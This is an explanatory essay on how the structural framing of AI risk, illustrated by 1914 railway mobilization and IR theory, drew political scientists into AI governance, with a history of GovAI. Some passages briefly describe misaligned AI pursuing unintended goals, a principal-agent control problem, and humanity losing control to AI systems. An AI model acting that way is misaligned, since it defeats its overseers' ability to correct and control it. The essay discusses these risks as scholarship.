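# How the structural framing of AI risk drew international relations and political science scholars into AI governance

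## The ideas from political science that the story needs

AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced AI came from computer scientists and philosophers. From about 2016 a small group of political scientists joined them, several from international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies war, peace and cooperation between states. They treated AI risk partly as a product of competition and weak institutions, so that some of it would remain even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody meant any harm. Political scientists had long applied this reasoning to war, and the outbreak of the First World War shows how it works.

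### The trains of 1914

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary set out to punish Serbia for the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Russia backed Serbia, France backed Russia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. The continental powers planned to move their armies to the frontier by rail, on schedules their military staffs had already prepared.

The German schedule left very little room for delay. In *New Light on 1914?*, an exchange among historians and political scientists, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) explain that Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could mobilize faster than Russia. Its staff therefore planned to leave the eastern border thinly held, send most of the army against France, and turn east before the Russians were ready. Once Russian preparations began, each day of waiting shortened the head start on which the plan depended. The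 route also ran through the Belgian railway junction at Liège, which the Germans had to seize before the Belgians could prepare its defense (Van Evera, 1984). For Germany, mobilizing meant attacking almost at once. The French commander, Joffre, also warned his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would give up ten to twelve miles of territory. One side's mobilization prompted the other's, and Ham, in *War by train timetable*, judges that stopping the trains would have been hard, though technically possible.

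The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). On this reading, cautious governments ended up in a catastrophe even though no train malfunctioned and nobody misused one.

Many historians think this account blames the politicians too little. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, historians, including Germans, have come to give German responsibility more weight than accident. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues took part in, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a small one against Serbia, because Russia was growing stronger and this might be their last good chance. The timetable may also have been more flexible than the generals admitted. Moltke, chief of the German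 general staff, told the Kaiser that the army could not go east to fight only Russia. Staab, of the army's railway department, was outraged when he learned of this after the war, and Tsouras (2013) reports that he wrote a book showing how he could have moved a million men east in ten days.

Marc Trachtenberg, the historian whose essay started the exchange, takes a position in between. He thinks Russia's general mobilization did cut off talks that might have produced a settlement, but adds that governments had only begun to talk seriously because the armies were moving. If Copeland is right, the railways explain the pace of the crisis better than its cause. But whoever wanted the war, the railway schedules left everyone else only a few days to stop it.

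### Structure, misuse and accident

Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which people act, and "agency" for what particular people choose to do. One way to tell which matters more is to imagine one person behaving differently and ask how far the danger would fall. A drunk signalman is a problem of agency, since replacing him with a sober one removes the danger. A calmer general in Moltke's position on July 30 would still have had the same war plan, the same Russian trains to worry about and the same few days. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which gave the structural perspective on AI its name, uses the railways as an illustration, while noting that scholars still argue about their role. It compares such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

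The line between structure and decisions is not sharp. In the introduction to *New Light on 1914?* the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls teaching new students a game in which two players each do the rational thing and both end up worse off. Occasionally a student would ask, "Who put the people in this situation?" The question also applies to 1914, since officers wrote the German war plan and could have written a different one. The situation in July 1914 looks like structure, but it looks more like a series of decisions if the story starts ten years earlier.

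Writers on AI risk had mostly traced harm to an agent. Misuse risk, for example, is the risk of harm from someone using AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malicious intent, as when a swindler fakes a relative's voice to get money. The usual remedies are to keep dangerous tools away from such people and to punish those who abuse them.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone, and the usual remedy is better engineering. Neither accident nor misuse fits Taylor's account of July 1914, in which the trains ran on schedule and the planners did their jobs.

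### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The governments of 1914 could not simply agree to stop their trains, partly because no authority above them could enforce the agreement. IR scholars call the absence of such an authority anarchy, a term that in their usage does not mean disorder. A government that wins a case at the World Trade Organization may get permission to raise its own tariffs in reply, but no higher authority can force the loser to comply. Inside a well-ordered country, as Fearon (1995) observes in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, anyone tempted to settle a dispute by organized violence has to reckon with a government that can punish them.

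Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses two games to show what follows. In the stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everybody likes the stag best, yet a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit, because the worst result is to stand guard alone. The prisoner's dilemma is harsher. There each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so a player who moves only once should cheat even if he trusts the other completely. The two games differ only in how each player ranks the top two results:

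| Result for one player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Best | Second |
| He cheats, the other cooperates | Second | Best |
| Both cheat | Third | Third |
| He cooperates, the other cheats | Worst | Worst |

The difference matters in practice. Reassurance can rescue a stag hunt, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs repeated play or some change in the payoffs.

Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 that is close to a worked example. Britain and Russia were each considering building a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the two lines would cancel each other out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building and, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

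A further difficulty is the security dilemma, in which much of what one state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

The severity of this dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measure it more formally as a ratio of costs. Jervis separates two questions. The first is whether a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of attack. If it does, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one of its own, and an arms race tends to die down. The second is whether striking first with existing forces gives an advantage, which determines how dangerous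 a crisis is. In 1914 most leaders wrongly believed that the attacker had the advantage, and their armies attacked each other until trenches and machine guns stopped them. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, concludes from three historical case studies that leaders' beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war even more than the balance itself does.

### Why rivals fail to strike a bargain

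Anarchy and the security dilemma explain why states arm and distrust each other, but Fearon argued that they do not explain why states fight. War kills people and destroys wealth, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer to war.

His argument supposes that states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B. If neither state likes or dislikes risk, fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer a peaceful division whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Since war always inflicts losses, that range always exists. If *p* is 0.6 and each state would lose 0.1, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

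Fearon finds two persuasive explanations for why states fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. The second, which matters more for what follows, is the commitment problem: rivals cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once power shifts. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns did not believe that Stalin would stop there, and the two countries fought a costly war.

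A large advantage to striking first creates the same trouble. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs a share of at least 0.65 to accept peace, but B will leave it no more than 0.55. No division is safe from a surprise attack, even though both sides would still do better by staying at peace. Fearon doubts that this happened in 1914, since the powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before the crisis. His own claim is more modest than Taylor's and easier to defend. He thinks it more likely that the perceived advantage of moving first shrank the range of workable bargains and left less room for diplomacy.

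Fearon gives more weight to German leaders' worry about how strong Russia would be in a few years. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans later on, but nothing would have held it to the promise. Fearon argues that a declining state in this position is less afraid of a future attack than of the peace it will have to accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, then showed that surprise attacks, preventive wars and wars over strategic territory share a mechanism, in which power can shift so far and so fast that promises made before the shift will not hold after it. That result is useful to anyone who expects a new technology to move power quickly from one state to another.

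Collective action problems can arise without any shift in power or fear of attack. Everyone in a group gains if all contribute to a shared good, but each member does better by letting the others contribute. An ally, for example, may spend little on its own army and rely on its partners' armies. A government can tax its people to pay for a shared good, but states have no government above them, so they have to rely on persuasion, side payments and threats.

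### What counts as good work

IR is only one part of political science. Most of the discipline studies politics inside countries, including elections, parties, legislatures, courts, and public opinion. Researchers there can often survey thousands of voters or compare hundreds of votes in a parliament, and their colleagues reward careful measurement and research designs that separate cause from coincidence.

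Scholars of war have fewer cases, and some of the events they most want to understand, such as a nuclear war between two armed powers, have never happened. They get credit for other things, such as a theory's importance, the range of things it explains and the policy advice that follows from it, which are the reasons Van Evera gives for thinking his own theory is good. He tests it on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. Fearon works with formal models instead. He thinks students of war already have a long list of conjectures, and that their main job is to take these apart and rebuild them into a coherent theory that can guide research.

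Scholars working in the two styles can disagree. Fearon reasoned that a strong offense might make states more careful, because losing a war would then more often mean losing everything. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that very few policymakers in history had thought that way. The line between IR and neighboring fields is also blurry. Many IR scholars use statistics, and before he turned to AI, Allan Dafoe had worked on methods of causal inference and on reputation and honor as motives for war.

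There are three competing accounts of how these scholars came to the subject. The first is that the structural framing drew them in, because it turned AI risk into a problem that students of war and institutions already knew how to study. The second is that personal networks, grant money and world events mattered more, and might have drawn in the same people under any framing. The third is that few came and most of political science stayed away.

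## The case that the structural framing opened the field

As long as AI risk meant faulty systems and malicious users, specialists on alliances or arms races had little to add. The case for the structural framing is that it made their expertise relevant. If sensible people under pressure can produce a disaster together, scholars who have spent their careers studying such disasters can contribute without learning to build a neural network or taking a view on whether machines will ever outthink people.

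The claim that the structural framing opened the field could mean that it made AI risk understandable to international relations and political science scholars, or that it drew them into AI governance. There is good evidence that it made the subject understandable to them, but much less that it drew them in.

### Looking further back than the last step

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published their article in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

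Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that analysts looked only at the end of the chain of causes. Analysts concerned with misuse look at the person who used the technology, and those concerned with accidents look at the system that failed, so the usual remedies target that person or system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to these remedies, but they thought the chain was often much longer and gave governments more chances to intervene than this approach suggested.

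One earlier cause to look for is a change that AI makes to the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better sensors and data processing might let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it had no aggressive aims. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI system was used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that nobody yet knew how plausible this was. They also gave economic examples, such as AI favoring big companies because it makes large-scale production cheaper.

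Existing pressures also shape what people do with AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

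Better engineering might have helped, but so would less pressure on the engineers. Regulators and courts can reduce that pressure within a country by setting rules that bind every company, but nobody has the authority to do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. An engineer can make such a weapon more reliable, but the decision to field it before it is reliable depends on what rivals are doing, which is the problem of anarchy.

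Zwetsloot and Dafoe then called for social scientists and historians to contribute, because many of them study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. People who worried about misuse were already learning from experts in biotechnology, and people who worried about accidents were turning to machine learning engineers. But most social scientists outside economics, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, had been slow to pay attention. The two also wanted work on international norms and institutions to begin while relations were fairly calm. Rivals had agreed on international rules before, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

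### Familiar questions in plain language

The article also lists questions to ask about any new technology. They contain almost no jargon, but a graduate student in IR would recognize most of them.

| Question about the technology | Concept behind it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Do defensive and offensive actions overlap? | Security dilemma | A rival who cannot tell the two apart has to fear both |
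| Does it create dual-use capabilities that spread easily? | Proliferation and arms control | Limits are hard to set when civilians and armies use the same thing |
| Does it add uncertainty or misunderstanding? | Private information and misperception | States that misjudge each other can miss a deal both prefer to war |
| Does it set private gain against public harm, or safety against performance? | Externalities and collective action | Each actor takes risks whose costs fall partly on others |
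| Does it make competition look winner-take-all? | Arms races and the commitment problem | Nobody can rely on the winner's promises, so nobody wants to come second |

Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, a state may break into a rival's computer network only to get warning of an attack, but the rival will see an intruder who could be preparing one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that scholars already called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" and that AI could make it worse.

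The last match is looser, because economists have studied winner-take-all contests at least as closely as IR scholars have, and patent races may be a better model than arms races for some of what AI companies do. Even a good match doesn't show that AI will behave as the theory predicts. But it gives a scholar a first hypothesis, a literature to cite and colleagues who can judge the result, which matter a lot to someone choosing a dissertation topic.

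### Advice to students in 2018

Dafoe had been recommending this kind of translation before the article appeared. In a May 2018 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he said that political scientists could fit advanced AI into "canonical problems" of their discipline. A student might study it as a dual-use technology, compare it with past attempts at international cooperation, or ask how governments promote leading industries. Few professors were working on advanced AI, but Dafoe thought many would be sympathetic if a student could fit the topic into "an existing scholarly vocabulary". He said he had been impressed by how many such professors he could find at Oxford and Yale.

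Dafoe also thought that AI could create extreme dangers even if algorithms stopped improving and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. These dangers included mass unemployment, a world economy run by a few giant firms, pervasive surveillance and less secure nuclear forces. A professor who dismissed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could therefore still supervise a thesis on submarines and satellite images.

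This interview is some of the most direct evidence that framing mattered, because in it Dafoe identifies who had to be persuaded and what persuaded them. The evidence is still thin, since he was recruiting at the time, was talking about two universities where he had worked, and gave no numbers. A willing supervisor also mainly helps students who already want to write about AI, and does not explain why they want to. Dafoe and others were working on AI before the article appeared in February 2019, so it cannot have recruited them. If framing opened the field, it must have done so partly through conversations and advice like this.

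### Three pictures of advanced AI

In 2020 Dafoe gave a fuller account of why AI governance needed social scientists. He distinguished three perspectives, which he considered compatible:

- The superintelligence perspective imagines one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The main fear is that people lose control of them.
- The ecology perspective imagines a great variety of AI systems, some of them like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together, or in combination with people, they outperform what humans can do today.
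- The general-purpose-technology perspective compares AI to steam power, electricity or computers, which changed many parts of the economy and society. Dafoe thought this was the closest of the three to what most economists and policy analysts believe.

Each of these suggests a different use of time and money. If superintelligence may emerge suddenly and soon, it makes sense to focus on the few groups most likely to build it, and to help them gain safety expertise and develop a careful culture. Most of that work is technical, although political science still has a part to play, since a race between those groups would tempt them to cut corners.

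On the other two views, the danger may be just as great, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and existing institutions have much more influence on the outcome. Dafoe's example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, effects that are hard to blame on a careless engineer. Similarly, anyone who wants to know whether cheap sensors and autonomous systems make nuclear war more likely has to understand deterrence, command and control, and how leaders behave in a crisis. Dafoe also cited Robert Powell on shifts in power that make bargains unreliable, and Jervis on changes in the offense-defense balance.

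He thought that even people who worried mainly about superintelligence could not ignore all this, because superintelligence would arrive in a world that more ordinary AI had already changed. He wanted the field to be a "metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island.

Two years later Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, replaced the three perspectives with three theoretical lenses: AI as a general-purpose technology, as an information technology and as an intelligence technology. He also extended the translation to the control problem, which is how to make sure that an advanced AI does what people intend, and which had seemed to belong entirely to engineers. Dafoe compared it to the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, and mentioned President Kennedy's struggles with his military chiefs during the Cuban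 Missile Crisis. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf, knows more than the principal, and may want something different. With AI, the agent might also be far more intelligent than the principal. Dafoe noted that AI researchers were doing almost all the work on this problem, and thought that experts on institutions could help.

The chapter opens *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. The handbook has a section on international politics, with chapters on the balance of power and on relations between the United States and China. So by then, academics could write about AI in the ordinary terms of IR. The contents list does not show whether the structural framing drew those contributors in, or whether they would have written about such a prominent technology anyway.

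### Which risks are structural?

People soon began to use "structural risk" for different things. Sam Clarke, then a researcher at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone, who also works on AI governance, tried to sort this out in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). Their main point was that structure is a perspective, not a fixed list of risks. Anyone can look at any risk and ask which incentives contribute to it. They argued that it therefore makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would, but not what share of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) is structural.

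They kept two rough groups, which follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. One contains AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or propagandists exploiting a language model that its makers released partly to improve their reputations. The other contains risks that AI makes worse even though they do not look like AI risks, such as a nuclear war that follows from better surveillance of missile sites. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. The engineers at Uber showed some incompetence, and propagandists have bad intentions. Clarke and Whittlestone also described a case that requires neither incompetence nor bad intentions, in which companies and armies gradually hand over control to AI systems because those that refuse cannot keep up.

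The Uber crash illustrates structural causes well, but it is a poor example of a structural risk in the strict sense of a risk that would remain much the same if any single person behaved better. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the pedestrian. The crash fits the strict definition only if the question is about the industry as a whole, where another engineer under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. This does not undermine Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, because they claimed only that career and market pressure had raised the risk of an accident.

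A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's piece objected to describing the crash simply as an accident, because the engineers must have realized they were making the car less safe and had put appearances first. Clarke replied that he had also listed structural causes, but agreed that the wording was unclear. He added that he now thought the categories mostly added confusion. In his view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of them. Each risk could be named after whatever it "mostly" comes from, but he did not think it was clear what "mostly" meant.

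That is a strong objection. The competition worked by making people careless, so there is no obvious way to divide responsibility for the pedestrian's death between carelessness and competition.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger drew the opposite lesson in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. In his view, "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when people saw the danger and did not take it seriously enough, and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

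Other safety researchers disagreed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded like the excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without talk of structure people would just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that work against caution. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a word for cases in which an AI kills everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that. He said newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted it. But he accepted that neither "accident" nor "misuse" would be a good description if two countries fought a war with advanced AI and humanity died in the crossfire.

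Shah's worry has substance, although much of this exchange was about the connotations of a word. A company that endangers the public could use competition as its defense. But structural explanations do not have to excuse anyone. One can hold Uber responsible for its choice about the brake and still want rules that make such choices less tempting. Another commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's piece suggested using the law's scale of blame, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. This scale is finer than the split between "accident" and "misuse", but it leaves out the pressure people were under.

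Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure as a lens, which answers most of these objections and fits the 2019 article, which presented the structural perspective as a complement to the other two, not a replacement. A historian of July 1914 can use the lens without knowing exactly where structural risk begins. But a lens that fits every risk does not help anyone decide which risk to work on first. The slides for Dafoe's 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, show how broad the idea could become. They list eight structural sources of risk, including high uncertainty, unclear responsibility, the technical difficulty of the subject and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the talk as reasons why AI is hard to govern. If all of them count, "structural" means little more than that politics makes the problem difficult.

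### Who uses the term now

The term has spread furthest among people who were already interested in AI safety. One commenter on Krueger's post first encountered it in the 2019 article, which was on the reading list for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). An introductory talk in Cambridge in February 2022, *How could AI governance go wrong?*, divided the risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, and used nuclear war as its example of a structural risk. Courses and talks like these can show newcomers that political scientists are useful, but they are less likely to reach political scientists who have never thought about AI.

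Some later writers have tried to make the concept more precise. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into those that begin with social pressures, those that begin with AI systems, and feedback loops in which each makes the other worse. For example, a race between countries can push a developer to release a system before testing it properly, and the system's abilities can intensify the race. Kilian admits that deciding which comes first is a chicken-and-egg problem. He also lists Clarke among those who believe that most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke and Whittlestone had written that it made no sense to ask what proportion of risks are structural. Kilian takes his methods from the study of complex systems and proposes simulations and scenario exercises. He considers research on structural risks still limited, with exceptions that include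 strategic weapons and deterrence, which IR scholars have long studied.

Other writers use a different word for structural risk or leave the category out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) and "systemic" risks, and adds that many real risks combine several causes or are hard to classify. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, base their argument on a trade-off between the two dangers in the title and discuss the social context at the end. They conclude that good governance seems essential for preventing catastrophic misuse.

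The most prominent recent use of the structural framing is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored. It lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and defines them as harms from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This is very close to the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and are not a strict classification.

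Later in the paper, however, Shah and colleagues add that the causes of structural risks develop so slowly that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. There was plenty of time while European armies were writing their railway plans, but not in the last days of July 1914. The paper's examples have also moved away from war, and include AI companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits, a loss of the sense of achievement, and humanity's gradual loss of control over politics and the economy. Only one example, that AI could upset the balance between attack and defense by making deniable attacks easier, comes straight from IR. The paper then excludes structural risks from its scope, partly because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer would find hard to create.

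## The Oxford group that became GovAI

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article in 2019, Dafoe had been building a research group for three years. GovAI traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford in 2017. The Oxford program became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. Dafoe's interests shaped much of the early work, and he was interested in AI before he became a political scientist.

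### From Cornell to AlphaGo

As a student, Dafoe followed Garry Kasparov's chess matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He also read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had a graph extending the growth of computing power far into the future. He told Wiblin and Harris that the graph was "sort of cheesy" but had convinced him that very powerful computers would exist within a hundred years. He thought Kurzweil was far too optimistic about how society would cope with them, and he looked for a discipline where he could study that question.

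Dafoe first tried a doctoral program in science and technology studies at Cornell. The department favored social constructivism, which explains a technology by looking closely at the people who made it and their interests. He wanted to explain larger patterns, such as the steady growth of computing power. In a later interview with Wiblin, he recalled the department answering that this was technological determinism, roughly the idea that technology drives history by its own logic, and that nobody serious believed it.

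Dafoe wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism, with Japan as one of the cases. The Tokugawa rulers had kept most foreigners out for two centuries, until Commodore Perry arrived with American warships in the 1850s and demanded trade. The regime fell in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and the new government began industrializing. Dafoe concluded that a group can build the society it wants only within limits set by military and economic competition. This is close to the structural perspective on AI, and he reached it through an argument about technology before he moved into political science. Dafoe gave this account of his thinking years later, so it may be tidier than what happened.

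Dafoe switched to political science intending to study what AI would do to jobs, but he turned to great-power war instead, which became the subject of his doctorate and his early work at Yale. AI remained something he talked about at parties. He used to reassure people that there was still time, because machines could not beat humans at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Dafoe had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, but he now decided not to wait and contacted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* and directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

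Dafoe had held something like the structural view for years, but he moved into AI only when a Go match prompted him to act on it, so the view does not explain the timing of his move.

### The talk in Boston

In 2017 Dafoe made his case at a Boston conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He started with war. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in the historical record, though most wars are fairly small. Some of his colleagues thought great-power war was obsolete, but he argued that there was still a small chance of another world war. When he extended the historical pattern to wars larger than any yet fought, most of the expected harm came from wars that would kill a billion people or more.

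Dafoe then argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal, because there would be about 10,000 trillion future lives if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. He told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously. This argument led him from war to AI, and it has nothing to do with structure. A scholar of war could reject it, perhaps because nobody has data on wars large enough to cause extinction, and still accept most of what followed.

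Later in the talk, Dafoe offered the structural argument as a conjecture. Making an advanced AI system do what people want may not be very hard if its developers have enough time to test it, as drug companies test a new medicine, but it may be almost impossible without that time. If so, the outcome depends heavily on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests, and a race would take away both. Dafoe then discussed questions closer to his own discipline, such as the balance of power and crisis stability. He also expected a kind of "AI nationalism", in which countries like France and Saudi Arabia, lacking a Google of their own, try to get a share of the industry.

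A few months later, he spoke on the subject at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. In the abstract for that talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) opened with much the same dangers as in his 80,000 Hours interview, from unemployment to strategic instability. He left out the trillions of future lives but still thought the consequences could dwarf other global concerns.

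### The research agenda

Dafoe finished the first draft of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and version 1.0 in August 2018. He wrote it for people who already prioritized extreme risks, and warned them that it might feel like a "firehose".

To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe imagined a leading AI lab that sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the lab could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations, persuasion and strategy within 6 to 24 months. He wanted researchers to work out in advance what the lab, governments and the public would need to know, and what agreements could keep firms and countries from racing. He described four possible catastrophes:

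- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons shift power from the public to its rulers.
- **Great-power war.** A state attacks because it fears a shift in power, or a crisis escalates faster than people can manage.
- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Someone builds a system whose goals do not fully match human values. Dafoe thought this much more likely if labs and countries were racing.
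- **Value erosion from competition.** Everyone gives up more and more of what they care about in order to keep up with rivals.

In the terms Dafoe and Zwetsloot used a year later, the first is mostly misuse and the third is an accident that competition makes more likely. The other two are largely structural, especially value erosion. Dafoe thought the right institutions could greatly reduce all four risks and perhaps eliminate them. This is an optimistic view for an IR scholar, since much of the field's work explains why states fail to build such institutions.

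Dafoe divided the research into three parts and compared the work to planning a new city. The first, the technical landscape, is like finding out the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI might be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe. The second, AI politics, is like finding out what residents, builders and businesses want and how they might get in each other's way. The third is like planning the best city they could build if they cooperated. He called this part "AI governance" in the Stanford abstract and "AI ideal governance" in the finished agenda, probably because the shorter name had come to mean the whole field.

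Many of the questions under AI politics come straight from IR:

- Could AI make it harder for a nuclear power to retaliate after an attack?
- Will it shift the offense-defense balance?
- Will it make crises faster, less predictable or less stable?
- What could start an international AI race, and how could states avoid or end one?
- Which standards, and what kinds of verification and enforcement, would make an agreement work?
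- When would a government treat AI research as a matter of national security and take control of it?
- Does it matter how large the leader's advantage is, or which country the leader is in?
- If governments come to see AI as the most important part of the economy, what happens to free trade?

Even so, IR fills a modest share of the agenda. Although a political scientist wrote most of it, the longest section covers the technical landscape. That section runs to about 19 pages, compared with 14 on AI politics and 4 on ideal governance. About 9 of the 14 pages on politics cover international security and international political economy. The technical emphasis makes sense if the political questions depend on what AI can do, but it also meant a lot of unfamiliar reading for newcomers from IR. Dafoe warned that getting up to speed could take several months.

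In the acknowledgments, he thanked about forty people, at least three of whom were established IR scholars: Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager. Many of the others were AI researchers, philosophers or members of the effective altruism community, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

### Five researchers in 2018

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2018*, the group had five full-time researchers, plus affiliates at universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Dafoe had told Wiblin and Harris that "almost a dozen" people were working on governance, presumably counting some of the affiliates. The report explains the new name as a way to signal the group's growth, which foundations were funding.

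The group's best-known work that year was a report on misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, surveyed how people might use AI to do harm, and more than 50 news outlets covered it. The report brought the group its first wide public audience, shortly before the group helped draw attention to structural risk.

Other work was closer to IR. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* compared China's ambitions with its actual capabilities. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote a paper on the offense-defense balance. Zwetsloot compiled a syllabus on AI and international security, partly for IR scholars who wanted to move into AI. Of the ten publications the annual report describes, these three and parts of the agenda would fit in an IR department. The rest included a survey of machine learning researchers about when AI would overtake humans, and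 two papers with Bostrom as an author.

One of the ten, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, made an argument much like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Two scholars at the University of Copenhagen wrote it with Matthijs Maas, a researcher in the group. They argued that existential risk researchers pay too much attention to the event that does the damage and too little to the weaknesses that leave a society exposed to it. They started from the study of existential risk, so it seems that one did not have to be a political scientist to see the problem this way.

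The staff's academic backgrounds were mixed too. Zwetsloot and Baobao Zhang, who worked with Dafoe on surveys, were political scientists, while Bostrom is a philosopher. Garfinkel, who had been in the Yale group from the beginning, had degrees in physics and in mathematics and philosophy, but he had picked up the concerns of IR. When Monrad and Stehlík asked him in *An Interview with Ben Garfinkel, Governance of AI Program Researcher* which problems deserved more attention, one of his answers was how rivals can make credible commitments. He also recommended a novel about a North Korean nuclear attack because it showed how international relations can go badly wrong "without ill-intent".

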